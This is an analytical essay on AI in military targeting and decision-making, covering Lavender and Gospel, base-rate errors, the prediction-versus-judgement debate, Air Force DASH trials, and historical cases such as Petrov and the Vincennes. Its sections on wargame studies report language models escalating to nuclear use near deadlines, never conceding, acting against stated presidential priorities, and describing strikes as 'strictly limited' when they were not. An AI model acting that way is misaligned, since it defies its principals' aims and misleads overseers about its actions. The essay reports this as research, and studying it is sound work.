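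Software that processes language can also miss what speakers mean. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and an Israeli system could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit, according to a person familiar with the work cited in a Washington Post investigation. The investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, also reported that an internal audit found some of the army's Arabic systems failing on important slang. A misread phone call can then become one of the features in somebody's score.

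### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the property being looked for. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 100,000 people are fighters, and a system detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 4,950 other people, so only about 15% of the 5,850 people on the list are fighters.

Now suppose the same system runs in a city with 20,000 fighters.

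| | City with 1,000 fighters | City with 20,000 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| People who are not fighters | 99,000 | 80,000 |
| Fighters flagged (90%) | 900 | 18,000 |
| Others flagged (5%) | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| Total flagged | 5,850 | 22,000 |
| Share of those flagged who are fighters | 15% | 82% |

The system is the same in both cities, but a person it flags is probably a civilian in the first and probably a fighter in the second. The first city has so many civilians that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the fighters. For 90% of the people flagged there to be fighters, the system would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 civilian in 1,000, instead of 1 in 20, while still detecting 900 fighters.

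Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference. The system classifies 94.95% of people correctly in the first city and 94% in the second, so its accuracy is slightly higher in the city where its list is far worse. A program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate in the first city.

A second check helps a lot if it is independent. If everyone on the first city's list faced a second, independent test with the same error rates, 810 fighters and about 248 others would remain, and the share of fighters would rise from 15% to 77%. But an analyst who rechecks the phone records that produced the score is not running an independent test, and is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

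### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known systems of this kind are Israel's Lavender, which scores people, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Outsiders know about them mostly from anonymous soldiers' accounts and the army's replies. Sylvia (2025) notes that the army has given no access to the systems, so outsiders cannot say exactly how they work.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the Lavender software in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of those accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Fortune could not verify the claims.

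Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred a likely method from a presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described "positive unlabeled learning", in which engineers give the software data on some people the army has marked as militants and on a much larger group with no label. The software looks for people in the larger group who resemble the marked ones. It gets no examples of confirmed civilians. Human Rights Watch believes the tool he presented was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and argues that the method relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

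Learning from marked examples can work when the examples are typical of the people an army is looking for, but there are reasons to doubt that they were typical here. An army mostly knows about the militants who were easiest to find. And according to Fortune's summary, the training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as suspicious.

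The features also look fragile. People familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. But civilians in a bombed territory also change homes and phones constantly. Engineers call this distribution shift, where the cases a system is used on differ from those it learned from. If everyone in the invented city is on the move, changing phones and addresses no longer distinguishes members from anyone else. Only the chat group still counts, so the man's odds fall from 60:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%, but software that uses the old weights will still report 38%.

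Officers choose Lavender's threshold, according to the reports that Human Rights Watch relies on. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview he gave with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak says the army lowered the threshold when it had hit all its targets and still had aircraft ready. If this is true, the weight the army gave to a civilian's life depended on how many aircraft were free that day. But Rehak and Woodcock rely largely on press investigations with anonymous sources, so the interview does not independently confirm those reports.

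Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms, according to the Washington Post investigation. One of them searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets, and a former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets Gospel's suggestions, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that his figures compare how fast the army could nominate targets and don't count attacks. In November 2023 the army announced that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

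Accounts differ most on how officers checked Lavender's suggestions. Abraham's sources said officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure he was male, according to a summary by Longreads (2024). The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that analysts must examine each target independently, according to a statement in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). In October 2026, it repeated that artificial intelligence "has never independently selected targets to strike", Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. But a database can hold a score for every person, and a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show how thorough the checks were.

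The Washington Post's later investigation, based on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, gives a more mixed picture. Vetting a suggestion from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources needed to confirm a Lavender suggestion from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration. Another source thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime but objected that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

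These accounts can all be true of different units, weeks and targets, but long checks can't have been normal if the army reviewed the whole list. Andersin puts the list at 37,000 people for the first six weeks of the war. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If 100 of them had been on duty at any time and had done nothing but check names, they would have needed 77 days at five hours per person, or less than a day at three minutes per person.

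The Post also reported that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the evidence, but a commander reading the daily report could not know which error rate to apply.

Another dispute is over how many expected civilian deaths the rules permitted in a strike. Two of Abraham's sources said the early rules allowed 15 or 20 when the target was a junior militant. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the army acknowledges using numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. One soldier in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham made with Rachel Szor, says 20 "became the benchmark". Such a threshold can become a permitted number of deaths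 if approving officers never reject a strike, and only records of rejected strikes would show whether that happened.

*NAZA* interviews 24 Israeli military personnel, but The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the interviewees describe many different subjects and that the film offers no independent verification. The number of witnesses therefore adds less to the claims about Lavender than it seems to.

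### What "90% accurate" could mean

Abraham's sources said the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. Fortune wrote that the system was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants". These statements may not mean the same thing, because "90% accurate" has several meanings, with very different consequences for the people on the list.

The 90% figure could mean that 90% of the 37,000 people flagged were militants, in which case about 3,700 were not. It could also mean that the system found 90% of all militants, which would not show how many civilians it also flagged. If there were 20,000 militants, the system would have flagged 18,000 of them, and the other 19,000 people on the list would have been civilians.

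Or it could mean that the system classified 90% of the whole population correctly. This can't be right for Gaza, where it would mean over 200,000 mistakes among more than two million people. At most 37,000 of these could be people wrongly on the list. The rest would have to be militants the system missed, several times as many as anyone thinks there were.

The reports fit the first meaning best, since they describe errors among the people Lavender identified. The figure still depends on what counted as an error. Longreads' summary of the investigation mentions people with only a loose connection to militant groups, while Common Dreams' summary mentions people marked for killing who were not in Hamas's military wing. Checkers might disagree about whether a policeman on the Hamas government's payroll, or a man who left the group years ago, was correctly identified.

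Rehak says the 10% error rate came from a single manual test inside the army, and no outsider has audited it. If officers lowered the threshold after that test, they added people whom the system rated as less likely to be militants, so the error rate probably rose. Records of later strikes may not give a more accurate figure either. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of +972's reporting, relays a claim that the army recorded every flagged person it killed as a terrorist.

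### What the data leave out

The software gives two people the same score if their recorded features are identical, even if they differ in other ways. If the data does not record whether a man has left an armed group, the software cannot distinguish a former member from a current one. One soldier told the Washington Post that facial recognition seemed to match people correctly with the photographs in Lavender's database, but that some soldiers feared nobody was checking whether those people were still active members.

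Old records cause the same trouble for places. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli army had put online, apparently by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuation and estimating civilian harm. Its population figures matched a census from ten years earlier. A building's use can also change while its record stays the same. The school in Minab had once stood inside the perimeter of a military compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times.

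An automated system can mistake missing data for evidence that people have left. The army tracked the evacuation of northern Gaza partly by locating mobile phones, and Human Rights Watch warns that this could lead commanders to believe an area was empty. Suppose a block normally has 2,000 residents and 1,000 working phones, and the system now detects 200 phones. It might estimate that 400 people remain. If half of the phones still there have flat batteries because the power is off, the real number is 800. A phone can also make someone seem present when he is not. A soldier in *NAZA* describes a strike on the home of a man who had gone out and left his phone behind. The strike killed his two daughters, who were at home.

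Deception is harder to put into a table because the enemy can change its methods. Software trained to spot one type of fabric over a rocket pit works until Hamas buys a different fabric. The software may then miss pits, and its lower count would look the same as if Hamas had dug fewer.

The law forbids soldiers from attacking a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. But surrender changes little that a camera records, and the fighter has the same face, phone and past as he had an hour earlier, so a score built from those features stays the same.

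Military Times also reports that in 2004 an American squad leader in Iraq, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system with features for young men, a car and a firing machine gun, but not for facial expressions, would give this scene the same score as an ambush.

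Engineers can fix some of these gaps. They can put dates on records, train a classifier on images of people surrendering, or compare old and new satellite pictures to find a new wall. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. But somebody first has to realise that the missing fact matters and find a way to measure it. Even then, a fighter may surrender in a way that none of the training images show.

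## Whether machines can predict while people judge

Software can compare millions of records, while people can notice that something missing from the records matters, so an obvious way to combine them is to have machines predict and people judge. British and American forces call such arrangements human-machine teaming. A British defence paper, *Concept information note 4* (2024), describes the growing use of teaming in decisions as "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", because data arrives faster than people can take it in. Dividing the work this way works well for some military tasks, such as forecasting supplies, but much less well for choosing targets or planning a campaign, where the software's predictions already contain judgements about what matters.

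### Four parts of a decision

The best-known argument for the division comes from Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) splits a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. "Prediction" has its statistical meaning of filling in missing information from the data at hand, so it includes naming the vehicle in a blurred photograph as well as forecasting where it will be tomorrow. Judgement means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model, "orient" corresponds to prediction and "decide" to judgement.

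Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, point out that armies automated other parts of the decision before prediction. Machines took over much of the action in the industrial era, and digital sensors and networks later took over much of the data collection. Each change created new work for people. For example, guided weapons let a smaller force attack more precisely, but commanding that force became more complicated and headquarters grew. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automated prediction to create new work for people too.

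### Why better prediction can make judgement more valuable

When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Economists call such goods complements, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think prediction and judgement are complements too.

Better prediction can make human judgement matter more. Suppose a convoy can take a long, safe road or a short one that has a 30% chance of being mined. The commander scores the long road at 0 and losing trucks to a mine at −40. He hasn't decided how to value arriving early. It is worth +10 if he puts the hungry garrison first, but −5 if he puts surprise first, because early trucks would give away an attack planned for that evening. Even at +10, the short road is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so he takes the long road without having to settle the question. If he then gets software that reliably detects mines, and it finds none, the short road is worth either +10 or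 −5, and he has to judge whether the garrison or surprise matters more.

In the economic theory behind this argument, prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, 2018). If the commander needs all day to choose between the garrison and surprise, he will take the long road anyway, and the mine detector will not help him. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that military AI will make people more important therefore holds only if commanders can still reach a judgement in the time they have.

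The theory also has implications for which ranks hold power. If a general can specify in advance what to do in every case, one judgement applies to thousands of cases and power moves to the top. Goldfarb and Lindsay mostly expect that each case will need a fresh judgement, which moves power down to whoever reads the prediction. They borrow General Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose decisions have political effects, and say that this corporal will also have to be good at reprogramming software.

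### Four arrangements

In a 2020 essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend different mixes of people and machines for different military tasks, depending on whether there is plenty of good data and whether someone can define the judgement beforehand.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement definable in advance** | Machines do it well (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
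| **Judgement difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence and planning) | People do it better (strategy and command) |

Software can order brakes for an army's trucks because the army knows how often they need replacing and agrees that they should be replaced. A weapon assigned to destroy enemy armour also has a clear aim, but with poor data it may fire on civilians or its own side. Software can help intelligence staff process their material, though Goldfarb and Lindsay stress that people must work hard to guide and audit the software. Strategy has neither enough data nor an agreed aim. Lindsay told Georgia Tech that people are needed to make moral decisions in "an incredibly confusing, fraught, scary situation".

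Real projects have failed in the top right box. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The aim was clear, but nobody had data on a real nuclear attack. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels in the 1980s. He argued that the programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change when it attacked. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, he wrote. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam soldiers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

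Tasks can also move from one category to another. In 2023, Lindsay gave ride-sharing as an example of a sensible division of work, with software finding the route and sending the bill while a human driver copes with crowded streets. In several American cities, software now drives taxis too. Sometimes a task seems to need human judgement only because nobody has collected enough data yet. In war, though, the enemy can make tasks harder to automate. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent to change the problem as soon as software gets good at solving it, or to poison the data. Even ordering spare parts becomes difficult if the enemy bombs the depots, because peacetime records no longer show what the army will use.

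### The judgements inside a prediction

Somebody has to choose what the software will predict. An army could use it to predict who belongs to an armed group, who will take part in an attack this week, or whose death would weaken the group most. Each question would produce a different list from the same phone records. Goldfarb and Lindsay count choosing the question as part of the human work, so the division between machine prediction and human judgement still holds for the army as a whole. But it may not hold for the officer who receives the list, since engineers may have chosen the question months earlier and he may not know that there was a choice. Goldfarb and Lindsay say it is an open question "who makes the motivating judgments and when".

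Ranking objects involves further judgements. Suppose software is 95% sure that one object is a supply truck and 60% sure that another is a rocket launcher. The truck comes first if the software ranks by certainty, but the launcher comes first, by 1.8 points to 0.95, if it multiplies certainty by importance and counts a launcher as worth three trucks. The engineer who set the launcher's importance could not have got it from a photograph, and was making the kind of judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for commanders. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system".

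The wording of a machine's prediction can also affect what people decide. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a test of language models in military decisions, cites psychological research in which people decided differently depending on whether the same information was presented as a gain or a loss. "A 90% chance that no civilian dies" and "a 10% chance of killing civilians" express the same prediction, but officers may react to them differently.

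These problems come partly from how Goldfarb and Lindsay define their terms. They take their model from Herbert Simon, who wrote, in a passage reproduced on the trade site OODA Loop, that a real decision involves values, facts, and inferences that people draw from both. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the values judgement, the facts data and the inferences prediction. But if people draw an inference partly from their values, it includes some judgement. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI can lead to better predictions*, Goldfarb defines judgement differently, as "anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data". With a definition this broad, the claim that people will keep the judgement is hard to test, because whenever a machine learns to do something, one can reclassify it as prediction and call whatever remains judgement.

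Language models make it hard in practice to divide prediction from judgement. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) cites COA-GPT, a 2024 system that uses a language model to draft courses of action, which contain aims and priorities as well as forecasts. Technically the model is still only predicting words, but when it writes that the brigade should take the bridge before the town, it is predicting what a staff officer would have judged. If judgement is said to begin only when the commander reads the draft, the division describes who approves the plan but not who weighed the bridge against the town.

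Hill and Gerras, writing in the US Army War College's online journal, question whether people should keep the judgement at all. They ask whether an AI programmed to minimise human risk might make more compassionate decisions about nuclear war than a leader assisted by AI. It might, but the programmers or their superiors would have made the hardest judgement in the case before the crisis began, by deciding that risk to human life comes before everything else, including deterrence and the defence of allies.

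### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and machines on the same tasks in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments cover battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. For two weeks, experienced officers worked with developers from industry and the Air Force on small programs to speed up battle management decisions.

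The DASH 2 experiment, in August 2025, tested the single step of choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* reports that two companies' programs generated over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. The U.S. Department of War says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

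These results are more informative than Maven's claimed 1,000 recommendations an hour, because the Air Force also checked how many of the options were usable. But 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review them all, and if 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid. The officer will want the software to pick out the best few, which it can do only if someone has defined "best". The extra options therefore create a demand for machine judgement as well as human judgement.

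DASH 3 compared whole courses of action produced by people and by machines. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce theirs, and that 48% of these were "viable and tactically valid". The best machine tool reached 97%, and the machines were up to 90% faster. If this means 90% less time, the fastest needed about two minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives the machines' time as tens of seconds.

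The gap between 48% and 97% is large, but the comparison favours the machines. The 97% is for the best tool, while the 48% seems to cover all the human plans, and the best human team presumably did better. The share of usable plans may also be the wrong measure, because a commander carries out only one plan, and experienced commanders often act on the first that comes to mind. If each human plan independently has a 48% chance of being sound, a team that draws up three has an 86% chance of producing at least one sound plan, though it still has to recognise which one is sound.

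Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for the experiments, said his staff saw no hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by the software. His team has an interest in the programme's success, and hallucinations are easy to miss. Breaking Defense contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

A tactically valid plan can still be a bad idea if, for example, it uses the right aircraft and missile to destroy a bridge that the army needs next week. DASH 2 left the choice of objective to people, as Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend. But Ohlund said afterwards that he wanted later experiments to use machines to help show the risk of each course of action and what it would gain or lose. Estimating how many aircraft a plan will lose is prediction, but deciding whether the bridge is worth three aircraft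 is judgement. A program that adds gains and losses into one total has to use some relative value for the bridge and the aircraft.

### Language models beside security experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people on decisions where the aims conflict. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research and put them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which Chinese militia boats surround an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, the team set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the Chinese boats, and the team had to plan what to do next. The designers made sure no choice was clearly best.

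The researchers then gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing. A single model played a whole team in each game, writing out a discussion between six imaginary experts before choosing. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the test. The more capable models resembled the experts less. Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9.

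"About as often" is a loose standard here. If half the teams choose an action, a simple calculation suggests that a difference of up to roughly 18 percentage points between the 48 human teams and the 80 simulated ones could fail to reach statistical significance. Some of the 16 matches may therefore hide real differences.

Payne, whose own experiment comes next, later summed up this study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people, but the results are more mixed. In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon select targets automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern. The models' reactions to instructions are more worrying. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's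 priorities to the briefing, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The simulated discussions were poor too. Lamparth and colleagues describe their tone as "farcical harmony", with little real exchange between the players. The choices did not differ significantly whether the imaginary experts were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A real staff is useful partly because its members disagree, but a commander who asked one of these models for a range of views would have got the same view from all six simulated advisers.

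### Newer models in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated nuclear crises with a total of 329 turns. No people took part. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power against another model or a copy of itself. On every turn it assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

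At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Nuclear threats mostly failed, with the opponent backing down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

The most interesting result concerns deadlines. Nine of the games were open-ended and twelve had a fixed final turn.

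| | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the end. Its output described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Payne suspects that the training meant to make such models harmless has made them reluctant to escalate, and that pressure can overcome this reluctance, though he admits he can't prove this from outside the company.

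The sample is small. GPT-5.2 won half of its 12 games against other models and lost all four open-ended ones, but there would have been about a 3% chance of those four all being among its losses even if deadlines had made no difference. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects. Some of the change is also sensible play, because a side that is losing on turn 19 of a 20-turn game has no reason to save its weapons. Real crises don't end on a known turn, and whoever survives has to live with the consequences of their actions.

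The models were often good at prediction, the task that the division assigns to machines. In the open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points on a scale where a full nuclear exchange scores 1,000. But the forecasts could fail when they mattered most. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Forecasts based on past behaviour were least reliable when the opponent had a reason to change, a problem that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect every intelligent enemy to cause.

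### What a simulated game can show

A war game can show that a model's advice depends on details that should matter less, or not at all. Researchers can easily run the same crisis many times, changing one sentence of the briefing each time, which no army could do with generals. Payne's tests with deadlines and Lamparth's with presidential priorities show that a model can look cautious in one test and behave quite differently in the next. Anyone who buys such a system should test it with several wordings and time limits.

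It is much harder to learn from these games how people or machines would behave in a real war, partly because nobody dies in them. Payne also told some players in their briefings that their opportunity might not come again, and described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the aggression may have come from players playing the roles they were given. His models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but the reasons a model gives for a move aren't necessarily why it made the move.

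Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the taboo people have kept since 1945, and suggests that machines may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between machines in a game and people in real life, and people may be readier to use weapons in a wargame than they would be in office. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that people and machines differ even within games. When the US military earlier replaced human players with computer models, play became more "rational" and involved more use of nuclear weapons. A fairer test of Payne's claim would put experts and current models through the same nuclear scenarios.

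Models also change quickly, so a result about GPT-5.2 is weak evidence about the model an armed force will be using in two years. Some tendencies may last, though, since Payne found similar styles of play when older models from the same companies played simpler games in an earlier study.

Neither experiment tested people and machines working together, since Lamparth's experts had no model to consult and nobody could overrule Payne's models. Armed forces, however, are proposing that an officer read a model's draft and then decide. To test this, researchers would need to give half of the expert teams a model's advice and compare their choices with those of the other half. The harm a model might do depends on how officers use its advice as well as on the advice itself, because they might ignore an aggressive model or stop thinking for themselves when using a mostly sensible one.

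### Which tasks divide cleanly

Prediction and judgement separate well when people with different aims would still agree on the right answer and can check it afterwards. A hawk and a pacifist can agree on how much fuel a brigade burned last week, whether a photograph shows a tank, and which aircraft can reach a certain valley by noon. Lindsay recommends concentrating on this kind of work in personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs.

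DASH 2 suggests that matching weapons to targets can be divided fairly well between people and software if a person has already approved the target and set the limits on harm to civilians. Those limits have to be explicit instructions. If the software may accept a little more danger to civilians for a quicker strike, the commander has to know how much more it may accept for a given gain in speed.

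Nominating people as targets is hard to divide into prediction by machines and judgement by people. The army has to decide what counts as membership before the software can look for members, and that decision affects who dies. Drafting courses of action is also hard to divide, because each draft assumes its own purpose for the operation. Advising in a crisis poses the same problem. Lamparth's game was designed to have no right answer, and Payne's had a winner only because he had defined winning.

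Even in logistics, where machines can make the forecast, some of the decisions that follow require human judgement. Software can estimate when two brigades will run out of shells. If there are only enough shells for one, someone has to decide which brigade will go without.

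## What happens when the person and the machine disagree

An officer who reads a machine's recommendation often has an opinion of his own. If he always follows the same one, the other adds nothing to his decisions. The officer and the machine together do better than either alone only if he can often tell which of them is wrong. People fail at this both by accepting bad advice from software and by rejecting or overlooking good information from it.

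### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction. No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket exhaust.

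Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, while a technical fault could easily produce a warning of five. Ground radar showed nothing, and he knew that the system was new, so a fault seemed the best explanation. The base rate also favoured a false alarm. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1%. About 99% of its alarms will then be false, even if it never misses an attack.

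He later said he had never been certain. One good decision can't show how often officers in his position would be right, though people often cite him as proof that a human should make the final decision. In a real attack that began with a few missiles, his reasoning would have delayed the warning.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and displays to track many aircraft at once. During the airliner's seven minutes in the air, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of its guns out of action.

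The Navy's investigation doesn't support the common account that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overrode it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats this account and uses it to illustrate the danger of rejecting a machine's output. The investigation report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings with comments by his superiors. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to do that. Crowe added that the sensors gave the crew no clear information that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter.

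Aegis recorded accurate measurements. Its tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily after take-off inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting the code the airport's control tower had assigned to it. This was evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but not proof, because a warplane can transmit the same type of code and use the same corridor.

The F-14 label came from a crew member, the ship's identification supervisor. Aircraft carry equipment that answers a radio query with a code, and he had pointed his query at Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. To follow the airliner as it flew away, he would have had to move the query by hand. He briefly received a military code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the label went into the system, where it looked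 to everyone else like a firm identification. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

Another sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although the screen at his station would have shown it climbing. The ship's senior air-defence officer passed this on to Captain Will Rogers without checking the readout in front of him. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Medical experts suggested that the sailor's mistake was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. This resembles the confirmation bias that investigators later found in the Kabul strike.

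Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute and had not answered repeated warnings. Ships were also under standing guidance to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a practice Crist set out to correct. Rogers therefore had less than five minutes to find evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

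In 1988 Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the investigation blamed the operators and cleared Aegis. That verdict is too simple, because the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used couldn't show altitude in real time, and the crew had to read it from smaller displays during a gunfight. Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe himself had at first repeated the crew's mistake, telling the public that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

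The crew overlooked correct measurements on one display and trusted a wrong label that a colleague had entered into the system. They did not reject a conclusion from Aegis, because it never identified the aircraft as an airliner. Designers can reduce the risk of overlooked data by making important measurements easier to see. Misplaced trust in a label is harder to fix, because once someone has typed an opinion into a computer, other people may take it for a measurement.

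### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews accepted both classifications. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar.

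The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This makes sense when dozens of missiles arrive at once, but the batteries in Iraq faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same airspace. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and some batteries had poor links even to their own headquarters.

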